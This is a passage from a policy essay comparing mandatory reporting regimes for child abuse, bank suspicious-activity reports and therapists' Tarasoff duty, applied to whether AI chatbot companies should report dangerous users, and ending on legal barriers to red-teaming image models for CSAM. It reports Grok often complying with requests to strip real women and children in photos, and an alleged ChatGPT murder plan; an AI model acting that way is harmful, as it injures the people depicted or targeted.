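Amazon's false reports identified nobody, so they wasted time but did not bring police to anyone's home. A false report about an identifiable user can do far more damage. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin so that a doctor could look at it before a video appointment. His phone copied the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him, as Kashmir Hill recounted in *The New York Times* in 2022. He lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number, all of which were with Google. The police obtained a warrant for everything in the account and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account. Hill found that much the same had happened to a father in Houston who photographed his son for a paediatrician.

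Google had used a classifier because matching against known images would not normally flag a new photograph. Classifiers are the only automatic way to find a child whose abuse is not yet on record, so switching them off would also do harm.

The San Francisco father had almost no legal remedy. Section 2258B would defeat a claim over the report unless he could prove something much worse than carelessness, such as malice. That immunity does not obviously cover closing his account, since this is not reporting, but Google could rely on its own terms and on Section 230's protection for restricting material in good faith. After asking a lawyer about the cost, he decided that a lawsuit was not worth $7,000. His only practical option was an internal appeal, which Google rejected even after he sent the police report that cleared him.

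## Mandatory reports of child abuse and suspicious bank transactions

Companies must report CSAM only once they know about it, but American teachers and doctors must report child abuse as soon as they suspect it, and banks must do so when they suspect money laundering. Both laws penalize people who fail to report and protect those who do. Each now produces more than four million reports a year. How well these duties have worked matters here because Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants chatbot companies to report users as banks report customers.

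### Who must report child abuse

In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe described "the battered-child syndrome" and warned that violence against children often went unreported. Within four years every American state had some form of mandatory reporting. Since 1974, states have needed such a law to receive federal grants for preventing child abuse, according to a 2022 investigation by ProPublica and NBC News. They must also give immunity to anyone who reports in good faith, so parents normally lose if they sue a teacher who honestly mistook a playground bruise for a sign of abuse.

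Nearly all states require members of particular professions, such as teachers, doctors and counsellors, to report child abuse. *A Statewide Study of the Public's Knowledge of Child Abuse Reporting Policies* (Walsh and Jones, 2015) counted 19 states or territories that required every adult to report. Professionals made over 70% of the referrals that agencies accepted in 2023, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*.

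The usual test for reporting is "reasonable suspicion" rather than proof, and the child protection agency then decides whether to investigate. The phrase has no agreed probability attached, so one doctor may report at a 5% chance of abuse and another only at 50%. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared doctors in the United States, where reporting is mandatory, with doctors in Germany, where it is not. It concluded that inconsistency in each doctor's own threshold influenced reporting more than the law did.

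### The latest American figures

Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and accepted 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), which analyses the latest federal report. The 2,058,720 accepted reports went to investigation or a milder "alternative response", in which the agency assesses the family and offers services without deciding whether abuse occurred. Agencies confirmed 532,228 children as victims, or 15.8% of those who received either response, and did not find enough evidence for another 56.2%. Most of the rest received the alternative response or were never the subject of an allegation, for example because the report concerned a sibling.

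An unconfirmed report may still be true, because small children often cannot describe what happened and adults lie. Child Welfare Monitor cites research suggesting that unconfirmed reports predict later reports almost as well as confirmed ones. Confirmation also depends on local rules. Maine confirms 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey 1.2, a nearly thirteenfold difference that is unlikely to reflect rates of abuse alone.

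Reports of child abuse have increased over the long term while confirmed cases have fallen. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) puts the fall since 1993 at 70% for sexual abuse and 63% for physical abuse, and says researchers disagree on the cause. Some of the recent decline may come from stricter criteria. New York now requires stronger evidence to confirm a case, and Texas has narrowed its definition of neglect. A falling share of confirmed reports therefore does not prove that teachers and doctors have become worse at spotting abuse.

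### When states widen the duty

Comparisons between places or periods give better evidence of the duty's effects. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) used records of 204,414 American children to compare states where every adult must report with other states. ProPublica and NBC News compared Pennsylvania before and after it widened its duty in 2014. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) studied Western Australia, which had no mandatory reporting until January 2009.

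| Comparison | Reports or investigations | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| US states with and without a universal duty, physical abuse, 2013 | No difference in rates | No difference in rates |
| Pennsylvania, abuse and serious neglect, 2010–14 and 2015–19 | Up 72%, to nearly 200,000 children | Up by 6,000 children |
| Pennsylvania, sexual abuse, same years | Up 42%, from 29,766 children to 42,366 | 10,410 children, then 10,399 |
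| Western Australia, sexual abuse, yearly averages for 2006–08 and 2009–12 | From 662 reports to 2,448 | From 160 to 327 |

A universal duty to report seems to change who reports more than it changes how much abuse agencies find. Ho and colleagues found that people without professional training were more likely to report in states with a universal duty. Agencies in those states were less likely to confirm a report, and this difference was almost twice as large for reports from non-professionals. But the study covers a single year, so other differences between the states could hide an effect on the total amount of abuse agencies find.

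Tougher penalties do not seem to increase reporting much either. *Examining Mandated Reporting Policies and Reports Rates and Likelihood of Substantiation* (Rosenberg, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no direct link between the severity of a state's penalties and either the number of reports or the share that agencies confirm. In the earlier model, a higher penalty for silence should lower the threshold for reporting and produce more reports. One likely explanation is that prosecutions are rare, so a harsher maximum sentence adds little to the penalty a teacher can expect. Teachers also have motives other than avoiding penalties. The sociologist Kelley Fong told ProPublica that almost every professional she interviewed had reported to help the family.

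### Pennsylvania and Western Australia

Pennsylvania changed its law because of a notorious failure to report abuse at Penn State University. An assistant football coach had told his supervisors that he saw another coach, Jerry Sandusky, molesting a boy in a shower, but Sandusky was not convicted until more than a decade later. Legislators then required tens of thousands more people to report, broadened the definition of abuse and raised the maximum penalty for failing to report to ten years in prison.

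The 72% increase means agencies investigated about 84,000 more children than in the previous five years. Since they confirmed 6,000 more victims, they investigated about 14 extra children for each extra victim. That could be worthwhile if an investigation does little harm to the other 13. But the broader definition probably accounts for some of the 6,000. And for sexual abuse, the crime that prompted the reforms, agencies investigated 12,600 more children and confirmed 11 fewer victims.

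The state did not prepare for the extra reports. In early 2015 about four in ten callers to its hotline gave up before anyone answered. Haven Evans, who worked there, told ProPublica that many professionals admitted they were calling to "cover their butt" because of the new penalties. Spending on investigations rose by only 6% from 2010 to 2015, according to News-Aegis' *Questions remain about effectiveness of legal reforms following Sandusky sexual abuse scandal*.

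Rachel Berger, a paediatrician who served on the task force behind the reforms, warned legislators in 2020 that the reforms might have made children less safe. Abuse killed or nearly killed 96 children in 2014 and 194 in 2021. State officials say that better record-keeping probably contributed to the increase, and the fentanyl epidemic may have too, so the reforms may have played no part. Todd Stephens, a legislator who helped lead the reforms, still defends them, saying that 6,000 more children may have received help.

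Western Australia had better results with a law that required doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police to report sexual abuse once they believed "on reasonable grounds" that it had occurred. The extra 1,786 reports a year led to 167 more confirmed cases, about one for every 11 reports. The number of victims found doubled, although the share of investigations that confirmed abuse fell from 35% to 24%. That share fell almost identically for sexual abuse in Pennsylvania, where the number of victims found did not rise.

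The most plausible reason is that Western Australia started with no duty to report. According to Mandate Now (2016), a British group that campaigns for mandatory reporting, teachers there made fewer reports than the police before the law and more afterwards. A first duty can prompt reports from people who had good grounds for suspicion but kept quiet. In Pennsylvania, which had required many professionals to report for decades, widening the duty mostly added people who knew less or were less sure.

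Growing public concern about abuse explains part of the Australian increase. *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* (2020) compares Western Australia with the state of Victoria, where the law did not change. In Western Australia, the number of children in reports of sexual abuse jumped from about 310 per 100,000 to about 540 in 2009 and 2010. Victoria's rate was still about 335 in 2009 but had reached 580 by 2012. The duty to report therefore probably caused most of the first jump in Western Australia, but less of the later growth.

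Western Australia's child protection agency also struggled at first, and the share of reports it investigated fell for two years before returning to its old level. The state has since extended the duty to psychologists, school counsellors and ministers of religion, among others, according to the state government's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Sexual Abuse in WA*.

### Harm and help from unconfirmed reports

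April Lee, a mother of three in Philadelphia, told a doctor that she was struggling after a rape. She suspects that someone at the clinic then called the hotline. Lee had once left her children with a friend for several days, and the child protection agency found that she was not caring for them adequately and took them away. She became homeless and addicted to drugs, and needed about five years to get all three children back. The agency had some grounds for concern, but a parent who hears Lee's story may well decide not to confide in a doctor.

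Some people avoid help because they fear being reported. Fong interviewed dozens of poor mothers in Rhode Island and Connecticut and found that this fear kept some of them from seeking public assistance. *Domestic and Family Violence Affecting Children and Young People*, a review of Australian research, describes pregnant girls who avoided medical care after violence at home because they feared a health worker would report them to child protection. The burden of reporting is also uneven. Black children make up about 42% of Philadelphia's children but were the subject of about 66% of reports to its child welfare agency.

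Defenders of mandatory reporting reply that an investigation can lead to help even if it does not confirm abuse. In 2024, 583,698 children whom agencies had not confirmed as victims received services after a report, compared with 296,738 confirmed victims, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026). If only confirmed cases counted as successes, the reports about roughly two thirds of these children would count as failures. Mandate Now adds that behaviour that worries a teacher is often a sign of a real need, whatever the cause.

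These figures do not show how many families wanted or benefited from the services, which can include foster care as well as counselling. The Western Australian study had no data on services. The defence seems strongest when a report leads to help that a struggling parent would accept, and much weaker when the family is only questioned and the case is then closed.

### Suspicious activity reports

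American banks file two main kinds of report on their customers. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. This rule requires no judgement, but it is easy to evade, since a drug dealer can split $30,000 into four deposits. For that reason, banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report since 1996 on anything that looks like money laundering or another crime. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains that regulators left "suspicious" vague on purpose so that launderers could not learn the rule. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which gives police and other agencies access to them.

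Federal law protects a bank from a customer's lawsuit over a report, and the text of this safe harbor does not mention good faith. Federal law also forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. This stops launderers from moving their money before the police arrive, but an honest customer never gets the chance to explain. One false report concerned Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

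The penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions are far larger than any a teacher faces for failing to report abuse. FinCEN fined TD Bank, a security company and a casino a total of more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Takáts notes that banks pay no fine for reporting a lawful transaction.

### The "crying wolf" model

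Takáts asks what happens when a bank faces a large fine for failing to report money laundering but none for a false report. In his model, the bank pays to check each transaction and receives a signal that is either alarming or reassuring. It then decides whether to report the transaction, and the government decides how hard to investigate. If the government later proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, it fines the bank. The bank can choose whether to report a transaction, but it cannot tell the government how suspicious the transaction seems.

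Suppose that 100 of a bank's 1,000 transactions involve money laundering, and that the bank's checks flag 80% of these and 20% of the lawful ones. The checks then flag 80 + 180 = 260 transactions. If the bank reports only those, 31% of its reports concern laundering, compared with 2.7% of the transactions it doesn't report. If it reports all 1,000, 10% of its reports concern laundering, which is the same rate the government would have known without any reports.

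A high enough fine makes the bank do just that. Let c be the cost of a report, w the probability that a reassuring transaction is laundering after all, g the probability that the government uncovers laundering nobody reported, and F the fine. The bank will report even a reassuring transaction if wgF > c, or

F > c / (wg).

With c at $500, w at 2.7% and g at 5%, this happens once the fine exceeds about $370,000.

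A fine can also be too low. If each check costs $100, checking every transaction and reporting the alarming ones costs an average of $230 per transaction. Doing so lowers the chance of a fine by 0.4 percentage points, because 8% of transactions are both alarming and criminal, and the government would have uncovered one in twenty of those. The bank will therefore check only if the fine exceeds $57,500. Fines between $57,500 and $370,000 lead to informative reports. A fine above $370,000 leaves society worse off than no fine, because society pays for the checks and the reports but learns nothing from them.

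The model also suggests that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government that takes laundering more seriously will investigate more, which makes silence riskier for the bank even at the same fine. If g doubled to 10%, the bank would start to report everything at a fine of $185,000. By this reasoning, Congress may have been wrong to raise fines after the September 2001 attacks.

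Takáts recommends lower fines, but these alone are not enough if reports are very cheap. Suppose that software cut the cost of a report to $10 while a check still cost $100. The bank would do nothing if the fine were below $22,000 and report everything if it were higher, so no fine would produce useful reports. A fee of $90 per report would raise the cost of a report to $100, and any fine between $31,500 and $74,000 would then produce useful reports. The fee works by charging the bank for false reports, which otherwise cost it almost nothing. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, because each bank would still save money by filing fewer reports.

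He also suggests that supervisors promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines, which would reduce the pressure to report everything.

### Have banks cried wolf?

The American figures that Takáts collected fit his prediction. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions were reporting transactions whether or not they were suspicious. But investigators also had new priorities after September 2001, so prosecutions might have fallen even if the reports had been excellent.

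Italian data point the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tracks individual banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is stronger evidence than national totals, but an inspector can teach a bank what to look for, and a fine does not. The result is therefore better evidence against a general fear of more reporting than against Takáts's warning about fines.

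American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. FinCEN does not say what share anyone used. At the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened in 2025 began with a bank or cash report. Most of those reports concerned suspicious activity, so that kind of report started about one investigation in ten. The FBI counted about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that named people it was investigating in five crime programmes. That is roughly one in 240 of the year's total, but the count leaves out every other agency and any report that becomes useful later.

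FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 people who search the reports, and 91% of those who query the data called it valuable. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. Respondents were also judging what their searches found, so their answers don't reflect the value of reports that nobody opens.

The ability to search reports also weakens Takáts's argument. Government users ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in 2025. A detective who types in a suspect's name will find the reports about that person, no matter how many useless ones the database holds about other people. Useless reports do the most damage when somebody has to read each one before acting, as Pennsylvania's hotline staff had to.

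### What would carry over to chatbots

Reports of violent threats are more like calls to a child abuse hotline than bank reports, because the police have to read them before the attack. A searchable archive could help with a suspect the police already know about, but it would also hold the private conversations of many harmless people.

If a duty to report on suspicion led OpenAI to report one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users each week, the company alone would send the police about 4.2 million reports a year. That is nearly as many as all American financial institutions file combined.

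Most of these reports would be wrong even if the classifier were very good. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless user in 10,000. Among 800 million users, it would flag 720 real attackers and about 80,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be right. Reports overwhelmed Pennsylvania's child abuse hotline even though the state confirmed abuse for about one in ten reported children.

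A reviewer also has less information than a teacher or a bank. The teacher sees the child nearly every day and can ask questions, and the bank usually knows the customer's name, address and past transactions. A chatbot company may have only the text and an email address. A phrase like "reasonable suspicion" would probably give each company a different threshold, as it seems to give each doctor, so a narrow duty should work better. Evidence on neglect, the vaguest kind of maltreatment, also suggests this. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) found that in states with universal reporting, agencies were less likely to confirm reports of neglect alone than other reports. However, neglect is probably harder to confirm under any law.

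Western Australia's experience is somewhat encouraging, because AI providers would also start with no duty to report threats. A first duty could lead to reports of cases like Van Rootselaar's, where some reviewers already wanted to call the police. But whoever receives the reports would need enough staff to read them from the first day, which neither Pennsylvania nor Western Australia had.

The finding that penalties hardly affect reports of child abuse probably would not carry over to AI providers. A teacher may never have heard of anyone being prosecuted for failing to report, whereas a company's lawyers would study every fine. Providers would respond more as banks do, so Takáts's warning about large fines applies more strongly to them.

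His fee would work well for providers because an automated report costs them almost nothing. But charging a company to warn the police of a massacre would look absurd, and no legislature is likely to try it. Requiring an employee to read the conversation before the company reports it would have much the same effect, because it would make each report more expensive. It would also make reports more accurate, which a fee alone would not. Without such a rule, a company can file many mistaken reports, as Amazon did with a million reports of CSAM.

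The ban on telling the customer about a report makes sense while the police are looking for a gun, but it is much harder to justify once they have decided that the user was writing a novel. The provider could safely tell the user at that point. Good-faith immunity would be easier to extend to AI providers than the banks' safe harbor, whose text would protect even a company that reported someone out of spite.

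The argument that unconfirmed reports can still bring help applies least well to chatbots. A child protection agency can offer counselling or parental support, but a report to the police about a chatbot user mostly brings police officers. A lonely user who talks about violence might accept a call from a crisis worker, so a system that sent uncertain cases to crisis workers first could do some good even when the suspicion was wrong.

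## The therapist's duty to protect

American psychotherapists' duty to protect came from a court, whereas legislatures created the duties to report for teachers and banks. In 1976 California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Most states have since adopted some version of the rule. The legal scholar Anat Lior wants courts to apply a narrow version to AI companies. One economist has estimated that the rule for therapists increased homicides by about 5%, but his evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

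### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, a student who had rejected him. Moore consulted two colleagues and decided that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital, at least for observation. Moore told the campus police, then wrote to their chief to ask for help.

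Officers detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter, ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes, and stopped any further attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar stopped going to therapy, persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and killed her on 27 October.

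Her parents sued the therapists, the university and the police. In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that the therapists had a duty to warn her. It added that the police could be liable too, because their bungled detention had put Poddar off therapy and so increased the danger (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, *Warning Third Parties*, 1993). Psychiatric associations objected, and the court, unusually, reheard the case.

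Lawyers now cite the second ruling, the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court cleared the police and replaced the duty to warn with a broader duty to protect. It held that the parents could sue but did not decide whether anyone had been careless. Moore had already called the police, but the judges thought this might not be enough, since the therapists knew that Poddar was free and still dangerous. An AI company that reported a user and then learned that officers had let the user go could face the same argument.

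### What the duty requires

The duty arises when a therapist concludes, or a competent therapist would have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. The victim must be foreseeable. The therapist does not have to interrogate the patient to find out who the victim is, but must act if a moment's thought would reveal who is in danger. Reasonable care may then mean warning the victim, telling someone who will pass the warning on, or calling the police. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* adds hospitalising the patient to the list.

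The judges based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. They cited earlier cases in which courts held doctors liable to people who caught a disease from patients the doctors had failed to diagnose. They held that the police had no such relationship with Poddar, even though officers had known about the threat and had taken him into custody. That holding is a problem for anyone suing an AI company, because the company has far less control over its users than an officer has over a prisoner.

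The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The Supreme Court of California replied that therapists need only exercise the ordinary skill of their profession, and that hindsight alone cannot prove negligence. It called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

Justice Mosk accepted the result only because these therapists had actually predicted that Poddar would kill. He would have limited the duty to cases of such actual knowledge. Justice Clark rejected the duty altogether. He predicted that psychiatrists would protect themselves by warning about and confining too many patients, and that potentially violent people would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts. He expected the result to be "a net increase in violence".

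By 1980 California's courts required a clearly defined victim or class of victims, according to *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), a doctoral thesis in economics. They refused to extend the duty to patients who threatened only themselves, but did extend it to other people hurt when a patient carried out a threat. In 1985 the legislature created a safe harbor for therapists whose patients make serious threats, who can discharge the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and by notifying the police. A 2013 amendment dropped the word "warn" from the name of the duty, but therapists still satisfy it the same way.

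Lior counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to disclose a threat, and 4 that have neither rule. The mandatory laws vary a good deal. Arizona's applies only when a patient explicitly threatens an identifiable victim with imminent death or serious harm, apparently intends to carry out the threat, and is able to. If OpenAI's account of Van Rootselaar's conversations is accurate, they would not have met that test. *Court responses to Tarasoff statutes* (2004) reviewed 76 cases and found that courts disagreed about whether the statutes created a duty.

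### How therapists responded

In 1987 Rosenhan and colleagues sent a questionnaire to about 1,800 psychiatrists and psychologists in California, and 872 replied. About 46% said they avoided counselling patients they considered dangerous. Of those, 40% said fear of liability was at least part of the reason, so the duty seems to have deterred nearly one therapist in five from counselling such patients. Many also mentioned the difficulty of the work or fear for their own safety.

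Sixty percent of the therapists surveyed thought patients held back at least somewhat once they knew the therapist might tell somebody. But 72% did not think they had ever lost a patient for that reason, and 37% said the ruling had led them to discuss violence more often. An earlier survey, from the year after the ruling, found a similar split, with 27% focusing more on dangerousness and 16% avoiding the subject.

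Therapists' fear was out of proportion to the number of lawsuits. Of the 872 therapists surveyed, almost half said they were more afraid of lawsuits since the ruling, but only two reported having faced one under it. More than half did not know about the 1985 statute that protected them.

These answers all come from people who had to guess what their patients were hiding and had some reason to exaggerate the harm done by a duty they disliked. Many would also have warned victims even without the duty. Only 2.5% said they would not, although 69% said it would depend on the circumstances.

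Police records give better evidence of what therapists did. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* (1998) examined every notification that the San Francisco police received under the statute from 1986 to 1990. There were only 337, in a city of about 750,000 people. In 1988 clinicians made 81 notifications but placed 3,777 patients in emergency confinement as a danger to others, though not all of those patients had threatened a particular person.

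The duty did not produce the flood of reports that followed the laws on child abuse and suspicious transactions, probably because therapists can protect a victim in other ways, such as hospitalising the patient, changing their medication or seeing them more often. Clark may have been right to worry that the duty would lead to more confinement, since Edwards cites a survey in which psychologists were 30% more likely to commit patients after the ruling. An AI provider has fewer alternatives, because bans and account limits do not restrain the user, so the same duty would probably lead providers to call the police much more readily.

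### Did the duty increase homicides?

Edwards tested Clark's prediction with homicide rates from 1981 to 2003 for the fifty states and the District of Columbia. His basic model is

ln(h) = αm + βd + controls + state effect + year effect

where h is the number of homicides per 100,000 people. The variable m is 1 in years when a state has a mandatory duty and 0 otherwise, and d does the same for a permissive rule. The state effect removes lasting differences between, say, Vermont and Louisiana, and the year effect removes national trends. The controls include unemployment, police spending and other crimes. What remains in α is roughly the percentage change in homicides after a state adopts a mandatory duty, compared with other states over the same period.

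*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014), the published version of the study, reports a 5% increase in homicides, or 0.4 per 100,000 people. If every state had the duty, that would be 1,000 extra deaths a year at the 1990 US population of about 250 million. The coefficients and standard errors in the 2011 version show how uncertain the estimates are.

| Legal rule | Homicides counted | Estimated change | 95% range |
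|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory duty | All | +6% | 0% to +12% |
| Mandatory duty | By people who were not strangers | +13% | +5% to +22% |
| Permissive rule | All | 0% | −10% to +11% |
| Courts had only hinted at a duty | By people who were not strangers | −16% | −28% to −3% |

The second row supports Edwards's theory, because therapists usually have to warn people whom the patient knows. The fourth row is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the prospect of a duty makes therapists and patients more guarded, homicides should not have fallen in states where courts had suggested they would impose one. But that group has only four states, so something unrelated may have caused the fall. Edwards recommends replacing mandatory duties with permissive rules or none, but the range for permissive rules is too wide to show that they are safer.

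Many states adopted the duty between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up murders in some cities. Edwards controls for crack, but he had to combine two measures, drug deaths before 1993 and cocaine arrests from then on. He also tested crimes that the laws should not affect and found no clear effect on car theft, larceny or robbery, which is reassuring. His main check used manslaughter, but the table for it in the thesis repeats almost every figure from the main homicide table, apparently because of a copying error, so it cannot support his conclusion.

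The estimate also looks large for the number of people the duty could affect. Scientific American's *When Doctors Diagnose Danger* puts the share of American violence attributable to major mental illness below 5%. If that held for homicide, the duty would have to double killings by people with major mental illness to raise the total by 5%. Therapists treat other people too, and Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. On that figure, killings by these people would still have to rise by half. That seems a large effect for a rule that led fewer than one in five therapists to avoid dangerous patients.

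Edwards suggests that patients conceal violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and that therapists turn dangerous people away, but he did not measure any of this directly. His later paper, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013), offers only partial support because it found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws but no effect on adults. If many adults had stopped confiding in therapists, one would expect some effect on adult suicide too. Clark's prediction is therefore plausible but unproven, and nobody has shown that the duty saves lives on balance either.

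### A narrow duty for AI providers

Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, proposes a duty to warn that would arise only when an AI system flags a user's behaviour and people then review it. The Tumbler Ridge case would qualify because OpenAI employees read the conversations that the company's software had flagged. Lior argues that a company with special knowledge of a serious threat should have to act on it, and that this duty is easier to justify for an AI company than for a therapist because the company owes its users much less confidentiality. Courts could treat these cases as ordinary negligence, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or why it gave a particular answer.

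Users can stop confiding in a chatbot just as patients can stop confiding in a therapist, whether or not the law protects their secrets, so the argument from confidentiality is weaker than it looks. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a company could also face a problem Clark described, where it risks a lawsuit whether it discloses a threat or keeps quiet.

Even if Edwards's finding were right, it would be a poor argument against the duty, because the argument only works if therapy prevents violence. In 1993, Rosenhan and colleagues said there was no decent evidence on whether it does. Nobody has shown that talking to ChatGPT prevents violence either. A dangerous user who stops using it may lose a chance to talk, but may also lose help with planning an attack.

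Lior acknowledges that violence is hard to predict. Only 4% of the therapists in the 1987 survey thought they could predict it very accurately, even though they had met their patients. Reviewers at an AI company usually have only text, and they are not clinicians. The California court could judge Moore by the standards of his profession, but there is no licence or established training for reviewing chatbot conversations, and hardly any research on it. A jury might judge reviewers by their own company's policy instead, which would give the company a reason to promise less.

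Human review would still remove many false reports. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 720 real attackers and about 80,000 other people. Suppose reviewers pass on 80% of the attackers and 5% of the others. The police would then receive 576 correct reports and about 4,000 false ones, so about one in eight would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the original alerts.

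But the reviewers would also have dismissed 144 attackers, and in each case a plaintiff could show that an employee had read the conversation. About 0.19% of the dismissed users would be attackers. In the earlier model, with $1 million in liability for not reporting an attacker and immunity for false reports, the reporting threshold was 0.05%, so the company would do better to ignore its reviewers and report everyone the classifier had flagged. The *Tarasoff* court's tolerance of reasonable mistakes could prevent this. If it reduced the expected liability for a careful dismissal to $200,000, the threshold would rise to 0.25%, above the 0.19% of dismissed users who are attackers, and the company would do better to accept its reviewers' decisions.

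The duty is also harder to apply to chatbots because violent talk to them often has no clear target, whereas Poddar's threat pointed to one woman. This matters less if the company only has to tell the police, who can visit a suspect without knowing a victim's name. But requiring an identifiable victim helps screen out idle talk, so dropping the requirement would produce more false reports.

Some chatbot cases would satisfy it easily. The man who told Claude he had bought a rifle also said his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband. Courts could start with cases like these, although the duty would then not cover a user who talked about attacking an unspecified school.

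Lior would also consider covering users who threaten only themselves, as in *Gavalas v. Google*, perhaps by having adults name an emergency contact. California's courts were unwilling to go that far for therapists.

### The incentive not to look

A therapist sees perhaps a hundred patients a year, while an AI company may have hundreds of millions of users. Lior would limit the duty to conversations that software flags as dangerous, so that companies don't monitor every user. She expects companies to prevent their staff from reading the rest.

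But if the duty begins only after a conversation is flagged and a person reads it, a company can avoid the duty by flagging fewer conversations or by letting software ban users without any employee reading what they wrote. Automatic bans would be especially hard to challenge, because the company could present them as a way to protect users' privacy.

Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, but her own trigger for the duty makes that harder. A court would abandon the narrow duty if it held a company responsible for flags nobody had read, but it would reward companies for getting rid of their reviewers if it applied the duty only after human review.

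*Tarasoff* avoids this problem for therapists by covering dangers they should have recognised. A therapist who changes the subject whenever a patient mentions a gun can still be liable. This works because listening to patients is already part of a therapist's job, and because other therapists can testify about what a competent one would have noticed. A chatbot company can serve millions of people without anyone reading their conversations, and there is no settled standard for how closely it should monitor them. If most companies stopped reading flagged conversations, each could say that it followed normal practice, although a court can find a whole industry careless.

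Companies are unlikely to stop monitoring completely, because they also need it to catch fraud and other misuse, and OpenAI built AutoInvestigator without a court telling it to. The more realistic danger is that they would monitor a little less, for example by employing fewer reviewers or raising the risk threshold for an alert from 1% to 5%. A company could defend either change, perhaps truthfully, as a way to reduce false reports and protect privacy, so a court would struggle to call it wilful blindness.

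Courts could reduce the problem by requiring a company to have someone promptly read the conversations its software flags as most serious. The company could then no longer escape the duty by leaving those conversations unread, but it could still decide which flags to call serious.

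## Testing AI models for illegal imagery

Duties to report or protect can make it expensive for a company to look for danger, but testing an image model for CSAM may itself be a crime. A developer that tries to generate CSAM to find out whether its model can, and succeeds, has created an illegal image and now possesses it. A developer that never tries commits no comparable offence, even if its customers go on to make thousands of such images.

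The problem drew wide attention after Christmas Eve 2025, when Elon Musk announced that xAI's chatbot Grok could edit pictures. In *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, the Stanford policy fellow Pfefferkorn (2026) writes that users asked Grok to strip real women and even children down to bikinis or less, and that it often complied. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* recounts that state attorneys general demanded immediate safeguards. Pfefferkorn proposes a safe harbor for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system as a malicious user would to find its weaknesses. She argues that the law deters companies from this work because it does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from offenders.

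Legal risk can explain only part of what went wrong with Grok. xAI could lawfully have tested, with consenting adults, whether Grok would undress people in photographs, and a bad result would have been a sign that it might do the same to children. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about Pfefferkorn's article, expresses doubt that xAI wants a safer model at all.

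### What American law forbids

Federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute or knowingly possess "child pornography", the statutory term for CSAM. The definition includes computer-generated images that look just like photographs of a real minor. It also covers pictures altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act, which have been illegal for about 30 years, according to Pfefferkorn in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* warns AI companies that a separate statute on obscene images can apply even when the child is imaginary.

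Pfefferkorn (2024) writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, a summary of her research, that the Constitution protects some AI-generated images as speech but not others, such as faked pornography of teenage girls. A tester can hardly rely on that distinction, because nobody knows before the model responds whether the image will resemble a real child or whether a jury would later find it obscene.

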